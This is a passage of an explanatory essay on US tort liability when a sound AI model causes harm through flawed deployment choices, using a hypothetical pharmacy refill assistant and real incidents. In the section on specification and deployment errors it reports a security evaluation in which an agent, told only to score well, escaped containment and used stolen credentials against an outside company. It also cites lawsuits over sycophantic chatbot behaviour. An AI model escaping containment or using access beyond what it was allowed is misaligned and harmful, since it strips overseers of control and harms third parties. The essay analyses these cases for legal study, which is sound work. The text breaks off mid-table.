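# Who is at fault when a sound AI model causes harm in a badly designed deployment

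## What is a sound model in a badly designed deployment, and what does tort law ask about it?

In the United States, who pays when an AI system injures a person or damages property depends mostly on tort law, the rules under which courts award money for harm that one party causes another. In much of the litigation so far, plaintiffs allege that the system itself misbehaved, for instance that a chatbot encouraged a young user's suicide. In a less familiar kind of case, the AI model works as its maker intended, but someone is harmed because a firm using the model gave it the wrong instructions, too much access or too few checks. Several companies have usually contributed to such a system, and a court has to decide whose choices were wrongful.

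A model is a trained mathematical function that turns inputs into outputs. Until recently, most commercial models were narrow, built for a single task such as diagnosing diseases or steering a car. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) contrasts them with foundation models, which developers train first on much of the text on the internet and then improve with further training. Firms have started to use these models as programmers, research assistants and customer-service agents. Foundation models are also called general-purpose models because people can use them for many tasks that their makers did not individually choose or test.

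Four parties are usually involved when such a model helps cause harm. The developer trains the model, the integrator builds an application on someone else's model, the deployer uses that application with its customers, its staff or the public, and the user types the request. One firm can hold several of these roles, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. The injured person may be the user or someone who never used the application.

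### The layers of a deployment

A model by itself only produces output. To use it, firms add instructions, data, tools, permissions, monitoring and human checks, which together make up the deployment. Control over these parts usually divides as follows, though contracts vary.

| Layer | What it does | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers, set in training, that fix the model's abilities and tendencies | Developer |
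| System prompt | Standing instructions that reach the model before any user speaks to it | Integrator, sometimes the deployer |
| Data | The records and documents that reach the model during a task | Integrator builds the connection; deployer holds the records |
| Tools and permissions | The actions the model can take in other software | Integrator builds them; deployer grants access |
| Monitoring | Logs, filters and alerts that catch bad output | Developer for the model service; integrator and deployer for the application |
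| Human review | A person's approval before an action takes effect | Deployer |
| Request | The immediate task | User |

Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) gives a shorter list for AI agents, which plan and carry out a series of steps on their own. It consists of the model, a "harness" of instructions and guardrails, the tools, and the environment in which the agent runs. Anthropic warns that attackers can exploit a well-trained model through a poorly configured harness, an overly permissive tool or an exposed environment, and it urges customers to think carefully about the data and permissions they grant. The company has a commercial interest in this view, since it makes the Claude models and its customers configure much of the rest.

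An academic paper, *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (Hilbert, 2026), draws the line in much the same place, however. It divides the life of a machine-learning system into five layers, from choosing the training objective to the duty of care after release. System prompts, guardrails, and the choice of audience and use all fall in the deployment layer, and Hilbert would hold the firm at that layer responsible for them. In one of his examples, an interface designer cut a chatbot's memory between conversational turns, so the chatbot never connected a question about a school shooting with later searches for a particular school and local gun stores. Hilbert would shift responsibility there from the model's developer toward the interface designer. This is a proposal for how courts should reason, and no court has adopted it as a rule. It also puts the "provider" and the deployer in a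 single layer, which is too coarse where one firm writes the system prompt and another puts the application in front of patients.

Each party also sees only part of the system. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the Model Spec, the company's published account of how its models should behave, covers the model but not the rest of the product. The model has only the current interaction to go on and rarely has information about the user's full situation or safeguards elsewhere. A model that processes an order therefore cannot normally tell whether another program or a person will check the order afterwards.

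### The refill case

In a hypothetical case, a software firm builds a pharmacy refill assistant on a general-purpose model that another company developed. In the system prompt, the firm instructs the assistant to complete refills without referring customers to a pharmacist. The assistant can write to the pharmacy's dispensing software but doesn't check for drug interactions. A pharmacy chain runs the assistant for its customers. A patient uses it to refill a prescription, takes the medicine with another drug that interacts with it, and is injured. The model never received the patient's record, and would have flagged the interaction if it had.

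The software firm is the integrator, the pharmacy chain is the deployer, and the company that trained the model is the developer. The model is sound by assumption, but in a real lawsuit the developer would have to present evidence of that, and the patient's lawyers would contest it.

### Sound for which use?

A sound model is one that behaves within its published specification and its documented error rates for a stated use. The error rates matter because a specification describes only the intended behaviour. OpenAI acknowledges that its production models do not yet fully reflect its specification, the Model Spec. Training can lag behind changes to the text, and no training process covers every situation that arises in use. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), the equivalent document for Anthropic's models, likewise acknowledges that Claude's behaviour might not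 always match the company's intentions. A developer's specification can therefore show a court what the developer meant to build, but only test results can show whether the model behaves that way.

The stated use matters even more. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) draws on traditional safety engineering, which assesses a system in the setting where people will use it. The paper gives the example of a humanoid robot. In a care home, the robot works close to frail people who may move unpredictably, so its designers need to limit the force it can apply. In a factory, the people at risk are mostly maintenance staff, and the most important control may be a way to switch off the robot's autonomy before they start work. We would therefore learn very little about the robot's safety in the care home from assessing the same robot in the factory.

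Safety engineers used to look mainly for breakdowns, such as a sticking valve, and assumed that a system working as intended was safe. That assumption became harder to defend with autonomous machines, and engineers, most explicitly in the car industry, now also assess the "safety of the intended function", meaning whether the system is safe when nothing in it has failed. The refill case is a failure of this kind, because every component did what its builder intended.

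A developer is unlikely to avoid the problem by assessing its model once, for all uses. Car-safety standards allow engineers to analyse a component separately from any particular vehicle, but McDermid and colleagues report that this is difficult in practice. One of them advised on a flat electric motor that a carmaker might fit singly on the rear axle, in pairs at the rear wheels, or in several other arrangements, and analysing every arrangement was harder than analysing one actual design. A general-purpose model has far more possible uses than a motor, so calling it sound without specifying a use means little.

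Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) go further in *AI safety is not a model property*, arguing that the field wrongly treats safety as something a model has or lacks. They compare building a model that nobody can misuse to building a computer that nobody can use for bad things. A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024), accepts part of this but rejects the blanket claim. It argues that some precautions work best in the model and others in the surrounding system or the setting of use, and that placing them takes judgement. The reply seems the better guide for assigning fault, because a developer can train a model to raise an alarm when a record shows a dangerous pair of drugs, but that training can't help if nobody gives the model the record.

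One objection is that the refill model isn't sound, because a careful assistant would have asked the patient about other medicines. Whether it is sound depends on how much the developer has the model defer to the firms that use it. Askell and colleagues want Claude to respect the right of "operators", the businesses building on Anthropic's platform, to make reasonable product decisions without justifying them. OpenAI separates defaults, which businesses and users can override, from hard rules, which they can't and which cover conduct that could contribute to direct physical harm. An instruction to keep refills moving looks like an ordinary product decision when nothing in the conversation points to danger, but it looks quite different when the model can see the patient's record. So a model that doesn't ask about other medicines can be within its specification in the first situation, but would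 be outside it if it stayed silent in the second. If the specification required that question before every refill, the same behaviour would be a fault in the model, and the patient's lawyers could argue that a reasonable developer would have included that requirement.

### Specification errors and deployment errors

Two kinds of mistake can turn a sound model into a dangerous application. A specification error is a mistake in the system's instructions, while a deployment error is a mistake in the access, data or checks it is given. In the refill case, the instruction not to refer customers to a pharmacist is a specification error. The missing record, the absent interaction check and the power to write directly to the dispensing system are deployment errors, which would remain even if the integrator deleted that instruction.

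Specification errors can also occur in an algorithm's objective, as well as in a prompt. Hilbert describes a healthcare algorithm, typical of tools that affect about 200 million people a year in the United States, whose designers used past healthcare costs as a stand-in for health needs. The algorithm followed its objective and biased access to extra care, ranking Black patients alongside White patients who were less sick.

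Specification and deployment errors often occur together. Hilbert also recounts a security evaluation in which an operator disabled a GPT model's safety controls and told it only to score well. Over four and a half days and roughly 17,600 recovered actions, the agent broke out of its containment and used stolen credentials to get into an unaffiliated company's systems. Telling the agent only to score well was a specification error, and disabling the controls was a deployment error. It is harder to say whether the model was sound, because OpenAI's own hard rules also cover illegal conduct.

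The distinction affects what evidence a claimant can find. A specification error usually leaves a text with an author and a date, and a lawyer would ask for the refill prompt first. Deployment errors are often omissions, so the software firm may never have written down a decision to leave out the patient's record. The patient would then have to show what information a reasonable firm would have connected to the model.

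### What tort law asks

A tort is an act or omission that causes harm the law recognises. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023), a primer for the US Congress, notes that tort law is largely state law, and that judges rather than legislatures developed most of its principles, case by case. The fifty states therefore have related but separate bodies of tort law, and the same facts can lead to different outcomes in different states.

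The most general tort is negligence, which is liability for failing to take reasonable care. The injured person, the plaintiff, must ordinarily prove each of its elements:

- **Duty.** The defendant owed the plaintiff a duty of care. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, stress that this duty does not come from contract. A company owes it to everyone whom its activities foreseeably put at risk, so the refill patient can sue a software firm they have never heard of.
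- **Breach.** The defendant failed to meet that duty. Courts look at precedent and expert opinion, and they generally treat a departure from the industry's safety standards as strong evidence of carelessness.
- **Damage.** The plaintiff suffered an injury that the law recognises. Bodily injury and property damage qualify. Courts are more reluctant where the plaintiff lost only money.
- **Causation.** The harm would not have happened but for the breach, and the link between them is direct enough that the defendant should answer for it. Harm that nobody could reasonably anticipate usually falls outside.

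Under strict liability, a defendant pays for the harm even if it took every sensible precaution. The usual example is products liability, the law on injuries from defective goods. The plaintiff generally has to prove that a commercial seller sold the product, that the product was already defective when sold, and that the defect caused the injury. One reason courts have given for this rule is that a business can bear or insure against the loss more easily than an individual consumer can. Importantly for AI, Van der Merwe and colleagues caution that products liability, despite its reputation for being strict, is a mixture of standards, some close to negligence, and that the mixture varies from state to state.

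### The three product defects

Definitions of a defect usually start from the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts*, whose 1998 volume on products liability sorts defects into three categories and gives a legal standard for each. Open Casebook's *Products Liability* reprints the definitions, which are in section 2. Restatements are summaries of judge-made law that the Institute, an organisation of judges, lawyers and legal scholars, writes mainly for courts (American Law Institute, 2025). Judges cite them heavily, but they bind nobody until a court or legislature adopts them.

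A product has a manufacturing defect when it "departs from its intended design", however careful the maker was. *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (Sharkey, 2024) gives the example of a Coca-Cola bottle that explodes in a customer's face because of a hairline fracture in the glass. The company is liable even if it inspected its bottles diligently, because the fractured bottle departed from its design.

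A product has a design defect when the seller, or someone earlier in the chain of distribution, could have reduced or avoided a foreseeable risk by adopting a reasonable alternative design, and the product is not reasonably safe without it. Suppose a factory makes every bottle exactly to specification, but the specification calls for glass too thin to hold the pressure on a hot day. The bottles have a design defect, and slightly thicker glass would be the reasonable alternative.

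A product has a warning defect when reasonable instructions or warnings could have reduced or avoided a foreseeable risk, and the product is not reasonably safe without them. For example, if a bottle is safe in a cupboard or refrigerator but can burst in a freezer, and its label doesn't mention freezers, the claim would be that the label is defective.

Only manufacturing defects create liability regardless of how careful the maker was. The other two categories depend on what was reasonable, which brings them close to negligence. Sharkey explains the difference historically, saying the arguments for strict liability were strong when a bottle departed from its design and weaker when plaintiffs challenged the design itself. Few states have adopted the Restatement's requirement that the plaintiff identify a reasonable alternative design, according to Sharkey, although most courts weigh a design's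 risks against its benefits in some form.

An injury does not prove a defect under any of these definitions. Open Casebook gives the example of a driver who crashed into a bicycle shop in a car that, as far as anyone could tell, was working properly. In the refill case, this raises the question of whether a court should examine the model or the finished assistant, including its prompt and permissions. The same facts may show a defect in the assistant but not in the model.

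Courts disagree on whether software is a product. *Are Apps Products?* (Sanchez, 2026) describes trial courts reaching inconsistent conclusions about apps, and the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence in Health* (2026) contrasts older rulings that confined products liability to tangible goods with newer ones that extend it to some software. If a court does not treat the assistant as a product, the patient can still sue in negligence, which Ramakrishnan considers the only tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing law.

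## Which AI failures count as manufacturing defects?

A manufacturing defect claim is the most attractive product claim for someone harmed by an AI system because it requires no proof of carelessness. But it applies only if the system departed from its intended design, and it is hard to say what a trained model's intended design is.

### What did the maker intend?

An engineer can compare a broken bottle with its intended design, a drawing that fixes the thickness of the glass. A court could take an AI model's intended design to be its weights, the published specification of its behaviour, the system prompt, or the safe result that the developer hoped for.

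If the weights count as the model's design, a model almost never has a manufacturing defect, however badly it behaves. Every copy has the same weights unless something corrupted the file. But the weights are an odd thing to call a design, because no engineer chose the individual numbers. Training adjusted them until the outputs scored well, and the developer had to test the model to learn how it behaved.

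The published specification is closer to what the developer intended. But if it counts as the intended design, every lapse from it is a manufacturing defect, including those that OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledge. Developers that publish demanding specifications would face the most liability, and could reduce it by publishing a vaguer document or none. Courts could soften this effect by distinguishing a specification's general aims from its hard rules, since a rule that no customer can override is more like a measurement on an engineering drawing.

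A system prompt is short and specific, so a departure from it is easier to prove. If the integrator served a different prompt from the one it approved, that is a clear departure. If the model received the approved prompt but ignored it, the dispute is about the model's reliability. Neither happened in the refill case, where the assistant followed the prompt the firm intended, though that prompt was a serious mistake.

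The safe result is the most demanding choice, because every injury departs from it.

### One bad output in a million

A model builds its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software that serves the model usually discards the least likely ones and draws one of the rest at random according to their probabilities. The same model can therefore answer a question safely for a thousand patients and dangerously for the next one.

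Suppose a pharmacy chain's refill assistant gives a dangerous answer once in a million requests and handles ten million requests a year. The chain should expect about ten dangerous answers a year, and its chance of a year with none is e⁻¹⁰, or roughly one in 22,000. The same arithmetic applies to a plant that cracks one bottle in a million, and the injured customers have much the same complaint, that they received a defective answer or bottle when other customers received a good one.

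A cracked bottle differs from the others before anyone touches it, so a perfect inspector could take it off the line and leave only safe bottles. Copies of a model can't be sorted this way because each one has the same small chance of giving a dangerous answer on every request. The model is more like a bottle whose specified glass breaks on one hot day in a million, and a complaint about that bottle is a complaint about its design.

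A claimant could argue that each answer is a product, so a dangerous answer is a defective unit. Some of the reasons for strict liability do apply, since the business can spread the loss and the patient can't trace a randomly generated answer to a careless act. But the individual answer has no specification to depart from. The developer intended a range of answers and knew that some would be wrong, so the bad answer came out of the intended process. Several legal scholars have proposed judging AI by the system's average performance instead of a single failure, which seems the better approach. A court would then have to decide whether a failure rate of one in a million is low enough, which is again a question about design.

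Removing the randomness would not change this. If the software always selected the most likely token, the same request would tend to produce the same answer each time, even when that answer was dangerous.

Recent writing on legal-research tools also treats such errors as design problems. In April 2026 the US Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit removed an appointed lawyer from an appeal and denied him payment. He had admitted that CoCounsel, an AI research platform from Thomson Reuters, fabricated quotations and misrepresented what courts had held. Nobody named Thomson Reuters in any proceeding. Austin Litle, Morris and Das (2026), in *When the Tool Breaks*, propose holding such vendors strictly liable for a design defect rather than a manufacturing defect. The defect is the deliberate choice of a "stochastic" architecture, one that generates text by chance, for high-stakes research. *When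 AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) argues that if fabrication can be calculated from a model's architecture and the mix of its input, it is a foreseeable engineering risk, which again points to a design defect.

Plaintiffs seem to see harmful chatbot conversations as design defects rather than manufacturing defects. The parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who they say took his life with ChatGPT's encouragement, brought design-defect and failure-to-warn claims against OpenAI in August 2025, according to Advocate Magazine's *ChatGPT will see you now*. The plaintiffs in a group of consolidated California cases against the company complain of ChatGPT's "sycophantic design", according to the National Law Review. Their lawyers would presumably have led with a manufacturing-defect claim if they thought one fitted.

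### When the company served something it did not intend

The manufacturing defect category fits much better when a company runs something other than what it meant to run. Between August and early September 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models complained that the answers had gotten worse. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) traced the problem to three bugs in the systems that run the models.

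- **Misrouting.** From 5 August, Anthropic's systems sent some requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for a coming version that could read much longer inputs. At first this affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. A routine change in how the company balanced its traffic pushed the figure to 16% at the worst point, on 31 August. About 30% of the users of Claude Code, its programming tool, had at least one message go astray.
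- **Corrupted output.** A wrong setting on some servers occasionally gave high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, so Thai or Chinese characters turned up in English answers.
- **Dropped tokens.** The software that picks out the likeliest tokens before the random draw sometimes lost the likeliest one of all. The cause was a hidden fault in a compiler, the program that translates engineers' code into instructions for the chip.

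The dropped tokens are probably the closest AI equivalent of the hairline fracture. Anthropic's weights had not changed, but the chip produced a result that the company's engineers had not intended, and users were affected at random. There was also a correct version to compare it with. A lawyer could still plead a design defect in the alternative, because Anthropic had chosen a fast, approximate way of ranking tokens and later switched to an exact method.

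If the degradation counted as a manufacturing defect, Anthropic's care in testing would not matter. In a negligence case, it would be central that the company's benchmarks and safety evaluations missed the degradation and that its privacy controls kept engineers from examining many of the conversations. The claimant would have more trouble with timing, because the defect must exist when the seller sells or distributes the product, and many users had subscribed before August. For their claims to succeed, a court would probably have to treat each response as a new distribution. The reported harm was also limited to poor answers, and a customer who lost only money would struggle to recover in tort.

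The two best-known incidents involving Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, concern the instructions given to the model. In May 2025 Grok began telling users of the social network X about "white genocide" in South Africa, whatever they had asked. In *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, VentureBeat reprinted the company's explanation that someone had made "an unauthorized modification" to the bot's prompt on 14 May, bypassing the review process for such changes. xAI promised to publish its prompts and to stop employees from changing them without review.

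In July 2025, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI blamed an update to a code path upstream of the bot and said the cause was "independent of the underlying language model", as quoted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *xAI apologizes for Grok's extremist antisemitic posts*. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that the update was live for 16 hours and restored old instructions, including one to reply like a human and keep the post engaging. xAI said these instructions caused Grok to "deviate from its intended behavior".

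That is close to an admission of a manufacturing defect, in almost the Restatement's own words. The defect would be in the finished chatbot. The model itself might well have been sound, because it followed the instructions it received. An employee's rule-breaking in May would not help xAI, just as a worker's failure to follow the inspection procedure would not help a bottler.

The July explanation is open to challenge, though. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reports that xAI had updated Grok's public instructions over the 4 July weekend, telling the bot to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". One of the old instructions that xAI blamed described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The two instructions are so similar that a claimant could argue xAI got roughly the design it had asked for. Blaming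 an accident is better for a company's reputation, but in court the company may prefer to defend a deliberate choice, because the claimant then has to show that the choice was unreasonable.

A court cannot tell from bad behaviour alone which category of defect applies. In the spring of 2026, users again complained that Claude Code had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes the complaints to three changes in the software around the model.

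| Change | What Anthropic meant to ship | What users got | Nearest category |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 March | A lower default for how long the model reasons, to cut delays | Exactly that, and they found the tool less intelligent | Design |
| 26 March | A one-time clearing of old reasoning when a user returned after an hour | Clearing on every later turn, so the model kept losing the reasons for its own actions | Manufacturing |
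| 16 April | A line in the system prompt limiting the length of answers | Exactly that line, which a wider test later linked to a 3% drop on one evaluation | Design |

To users, this looked like one broad decline in quality. Only the company's records of what it meant to ship can distinguish the bug from the two decisions, and a claimant would have to obtain those records through the court.

Even the bug of 26 March may not be a manufacturing defect, because the mistake was in the code Anthropic's engineers wrote, and the program ran as written. If the code is the intended design, the design was bad but the program followed it. If the intended design is what the engineers meant the code to do, then every programming error is a manufacturing defect. The compiler fault doesn't raise this problem because the running program differed from the written code.

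The refill case would fit the category of manufacturing defects if the software firm had approved a prompt telling the assistant to refer doubtful refills to a pharmacist, but an update had restored an older prompt without that line. The patient would then have a strong manufacturing claim against the firm, but still none against the model's developer.

### Inferring a defect from the accident

Often the injured person cannot say what went wrong inside the product. For such cases courts developed the malfunction doctrine, now section 3 of the Restatement's volume on products liability. A jury may infer a defect without proof of a specific one if the accident was of a kind that "ordinarily occurs as a result of product defect" and did not result solely from other causes. The doctrine grew out of a negligence rule from an 1863 English case in which a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse window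 onto a passer-by. Henderson (1997), one of the volume's two lead drafters, notes in *Restatement Third, Torts* that courts apply section 3 mostly to manufacturing defects, though it is not limited to them.

The most detailed recent treatment comes from an airbag case. Millentine Coates said that the airbags of her 2002 Ford Explorer went off without cause on a highway in the US Virgin Islands, making her lose control and hit a hillside. The car's control module had recorded neither the deployment nor the crash. Her expert found old fault codes suspicious but could not say that they had caused the deployment, and nobody did the further dismantling he proposed. In *Coates v. Ford Motor Company*, the US Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit ruled for Ford on two grounds (Porter, 2026). Coates could not use the doctrine because she still had the car and could have inspected it fully. And after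 14 years, three owners and several accidents and repairs, a jury could only guess whether any defect dated from the original sale. Courts differ on the first ground, and some have let plaintiffs use the doctrine when the product is still available.

Claimants have already tried the doctrine on complex machines, including a patient who used it against the maker of the da Vinci surgical robot (Beglinger 2019). *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022) suggests applying it to AI that plainly does not work, where the errors are hard to sort into the usual categories. The doctrine would help a claimant if a refill assistant dispensed a drug that nobody had prescribed, because working pharmacy software doesn't do that.

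It helps much less with an ordinary wrong answer, because models have known error rates and can easily give a wrong answer without any defect. There are also many other possible causes in the layers of a deployment, and the claimant has to give the jury some reason to discount them. In the refill case, the integrator's instruction and the missing record are enough to explain the accident, so there is little basis for inferring a defect in the model as well.

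Porter was wary of the doctrine in *Coates* partly because a product has normally left the maker's control before the accident, which makes blaming the maker more speculative. That reason is weaker for a model that runs on its developer's own servers. *Coates* also requires the injured person to have the product inspected. A patient can't take a hosted model apart, but the developer still holds it, so a court following *Coates* would probably expect the patient's experts to seek access and test it. They might run the same request many thousands of times to estimate how often it goes wrong. If the company has overwritten the faulty configuration, as firms usually do when they fix a problem, the patient is closer to a driver whose mechanic has thrown the airbag away. Missing conversation logs might not excuse the patient from inspecting, since Porter rejected the argument that the module's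 failure to record data was equivalent to its destruction.

### The perfection tax

Mark Geistfeld, a law professor at New York University and the reporter for the American Law Institute's project on civil liability for AI, argued in July 2026 that the Restatement's definitions go wrong when courts apply them to AI safety measures. He begins with section 402A of an earlier Restatement, which set out strict products liability. Lawyers widely assume that the section was written with manufacturing defects in mind, so the 1998 volume defined such defects as departures from the design, and therefore from the maker's "manifest intent". It defined malfunctions in the same way because virtually all malfunctions in physical goods come from manufacturing defects.

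Defining a malfunction as a departure from the maker's intent works for an airbag. The carmaker intends the airbag to inflate when certain physical triggers occur. If it inflates on those triggers and the passenger is still hurt, it has done what the carmaker intended and has not malfunctioned.

Geistfeld argues that AI safety measures are different because developers typically state them as harms to prevent, such as "do not crash" or "filter harmful content", so the manifest intent is the safe outcome. Any harm the measure was meant to prevent then departs from that intent and counts as a malfunction, which automatically triggers strict liability, however careful the design and however unavoidable the failure. Geistfeld calls this a "perfection tax" because it penalises measures that reduce harm. A developer whose filter stops 99% of dangerous answers would be liable for harm from the remaining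 1% without any showing of fault, while a developer with no filter would have no such intent to depart from.

Building on work by Michael Green, he proposes returning to what he takes to be the original meaning of section 402A. On this reading, the section rests on a warranty imposed by the common law rather than by contract, so a seller cannot avoid liability because of a disclaimer or because it had no contract with the victim. A product breaches this warranty when it malfunctions in a way that frustrates consumers' expectations. The court would ask whether the safety measure performed more dangerously than consumers would expect after an adequate warning of its inherent dangers. Informed consumers do not expect a system to eliminate every risk, so an injury alone would not prove a breach, and the tax would disappear.

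The airbag comparison also suggests a reply to Geistfeld's problem. Carmakers intend airbags to protect people, just as developers intend self-driving cars not to crash. Courts avoid a perfection tax on airbags by comparing the product with its designed triggers rather than with that purpose. They could do the same for AI when they have something more specific than the purpose to compare it with. A content filter, for example, usually has a threshold that engineers set and a miss rate that they measure, and a court could treat those as the design. The problem is most serious when nothing so specific exists, as with a model that has learned to avoid dangerous medical advice in general.

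In the refill case, if the developer's manifest intent was that its model should never contribute to physical harm, the patient's injury departs from that intent, and the developer is strictly liable even though the integrator never sent the patient's record. Geistfeld's test gives a more sensible answer. The assistant fails the test because patients expect a pharmacy's refill system to catch dangerous drug combinations. The model passes because its customer, the integrator, is a software firm and knows that a model can't consider a record it never receives. A notice that the assistant doesn't check for interactions would complicate the finding against the assistant, but the danger was hardly inherent, since the integrator could have added the check.

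Henderson had objected to this kind of test long before, because he thought consumer expectations were too vague to serve as an independent test of a design. He also argued that reasonable consumers can expect only a reasonably designed product with reasonable warnings. If so, Geistfeld's question becomes the risk-utility test that most courts already use. Vagueness is a problem with AI because people's expectations of it change from year to year. The kind of error matters too. A patient may forgive a misspelt drug name far more readily than a wrong dose. *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* (2024) points out that developers almost always measure how often a model errs but seldom study the nature of its errors.

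The choice between the Restatement's design test and Geistfeld's would matter most to claimants who can't describe a better design. This is common with trained networks, because even the developer may not know which change in training would have prevented a particular answer. Such claims usually fail under the Restatement's test but could succeed under Geistfeld's if the error was bad enough to defeat what informed users expect. Ramakrishnan would instead help these claimants by adding a malfunction rule to negligence.

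## When is a deployment choice a design defect?

Someone injured by an AI system may not know how to retrain the model but can often describe a safer deployment. In the refill case, the software firm could have connected the patient's record, added an interaction check or deleted one line of the prompt. A design-defect claim depends on whether any of these changes was worth making. Most US courts decide that by comparing the risk a change would remove with what the change would cost.

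### The risk-utility test

The comparison comes from negligence law. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a barge broke loose in New York harbour while its attendant was ashore, and the court had to decide whether the owner should have kept someone aboard. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that an owner must take a precaution if its burden, B, is less than the probability of the harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L:

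B < P × L

Under this formula, a firm facing a 1% chance of a $1 million loss should spend up to $10,000 to eliminate that risk. A precaution that only lowers the chance from 1% to 0.4% is worth up to $6,000, because P is then the reduction in probability.

In *Manufacturers' Liability for Defective Product Designs*, Twerski and Henderson (2009) explain how this reasoning entered the Restatement's products volume, which they drafted. Section 2(b), which defines a design defect, was their attempt to put Hand's formula in plain words. The reasonable alternative design is the precaution, and "not reasonably safe" means the maker could have adopted it at acceptable cost. They kept "negligence" and "fault" out of the main text because many courts were attached to the language of strict liability, and they did not want to become known as "the guys who tried to kill strict products liability".

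The court compares the product's design with one alternative version of the same product. It doesn't ask whether the whole category of product does more harm than good, an approach that Twerski and Henderson call category liability and report that American courts have never imposed. The refill patient therefore can't argue that pharmacies shouldn't use AI assistants at all, or propose an assistant that never completes a refill, since that would be a different product. In the notes to their model jury charge, the New Jersey Courts call the question a "micro-balance" and record the criticism that an older list of seven factors failed to focus jurors on the product and the proposed alternative. Under the same charge, even if the technology for a safer design existed, jurors must still decide whether adopting it was reasonable.

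An alternative design can have drawbacks besides its price. *Differentiating Strict Products Liability's Cost-Benefit Analysis from Negligence* (Rothstein and Coleman, 2022) gives the example of a lawnmower without a safety guard, which may be cheaper, lighter and easier to steer than one with a guard. An alternative can also create new dangers. In a case from CALI's *Design Defects (Socratic Script)*, a law-school teaching text, a man died when his Ford Excursion rolled over. His widow's expert proposed a stronger roof that would have cost $70 and added 70 pounds. Ford disputed that the design was feasible. A carmaker could also object that weight at the top of a tall vehicle makes it easier to roll, and a jury would have to subtract any deaths in extra rollovers from the lives the stronger roof saved.

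Scholars disagree about how often plaintiffs must identify an alternative design. Sharkey counts few states that have formally adopted the requirement. Twerski and Henderson looked at which cases reach a jury and concluded that, in the great majority of states, a plaintiff needs plausible proof of a reasonable alternative design to get there. They were defending the Restatement's test, which they had drafted, and Nevada's highest court later declined to adopt it in the Excursion case. Even where the law doesn't require an alternative, a patient who can point to a missing interaction check has a much easier case to explain.

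Although this test is close to negligence, Rothstein and Coleman argue that courts can weigh costs and benefits and still apply a stricter standard. One way is to judge the design by what people know at the time of the trial. Most courts use what was knowable at the time of sale, according to Twerski and Henderson. The choice could matter a lot for AI agents, because firms learned about many of the agents' failures only after customers had started using them. Ramakrishnan prefers ordinary negligence for general-purpose models partly because it takes more account of a risky activity's benefits to outsiders, whereas products liability focuses on consumers.

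### California's instruction 1204

California's pattern jury instruction 1204, reprinted in Plaintiff Magazine's *Products-liability jury instructions*, shows how juries apply the risk-utility test, which California calls the "risk-benefit test". The plaintiff must prove that the defendant made, distributed or sold the product, that the plaintiff was harmed, and that the product's design was a substantial factor in causing the harm. The jury must then find for the plaintiff unless the defendant proves that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Jurors consider five factors in deciding whether they do.

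| Factor in instruction 1204 | Likely evidence in the refill case |
|---|---|
| Gravity of the potential harm | Medical records of patients injured by drug interactions |
| Likelihood of the harm | Number of injuries per refill, from the pharmacy's logs |
| Feasibility of a safer alternative at the time of manufacture | Interaction checkers already on sale to pharmacies |
| Cost of the alternative | Licence fees, engineering time, pharmacists' time |
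| Disadvantages of the alternative | False alarms, and patients who go without medicine while someone sorts them out |

In most states, the patient would need an expert to propose an interaction check and estimate its cost and effect. California shifts the burden of proof to the software firm, which has to produce the estimates and persuade the jury, and loses if the evidence is evenly balanced. The California Supreme Court set out this rule in *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), reasoning that the maker has the technical knowledge. That reasoning applies strongly to AI deployments, since the integrator holds the prompt, the list of permissions and the logs.

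The patient gets no such help on a negligence claim. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1221. Negligence*, jurors still weigh the likelihood and severity of harm against the burden of safety measures, but only based on what the defendant knew or should have known. The patient also keeps the burden of proof.

Even with the shift, the patient could not easily hold the model's developer liable. The patient must first prove that the model's design was a substantial factor in the injury, and the developer would reply that its model followed a customer's instruction and never received the record.

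### What would an ordinary patient expect?

Under *Barker*, California plaintiffs can also prove a design defective by showing that the product fails to perform as safely as an ordinary consumer would expect, even if its benefits outweigh its risks. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1203. Strict Liability* (2025) sets out how this consumer-expectations test works. The judge first decides whether ordinary consumers can form minimum expectations about the product's safety in the circumstances of the accident. If they can, jurors rely on their own sense of what is safe. Experts generally may not testify about what consumers expect, and the manufacturer may not defend the design with evidence of costs and benefits.

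A complicated product can still come under the consumer expectations test if it fails in a way anyone would recognise as unsafe. Few people could explain how a car's steering works, but everyone expects the wheel not to come off in their hands. The test does not apply when jurors have no everyday experience to draw on, and they must then weigh risks and benefits instead.

Twerski and Henderson think the test is unworkable when a product does what its maker intended, because jurors would rely on their own experience instead of the evidence. Liability would then depend on "the jury's whim", and a maker could lose even if no affordable redesign would have prevented the accident.

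The refill patient would probably do well against the software firm under this test, as under Geistfeld's version. If the judge let the jury apply it, the firm could not tell jurors what an interaction check would have cost. The test fits a claim against the model's developer much less well, because patients may not know that the pharmacy uses a model and have no settled expectations of it. Under the Judicial Council's notes, experts may also describe what consumers expect when a specialised group uses the product, so the developer could offer evidence of what software firms expect from a model.

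### The refill case in numbers

All the figures in this example are invented. Suppose the assistant handles 1,000,000 refills a year and contributes to 4 serious injuries, each costing $500,000. The expected loss is $2 million a year, or $2 per refill. The patient's lawyers propose three alternatives.

| Alternative | Extra cost per year | Injuries prevented per year | Loss avoided | Is it worth the cost? |
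|---|---|---|---|---|
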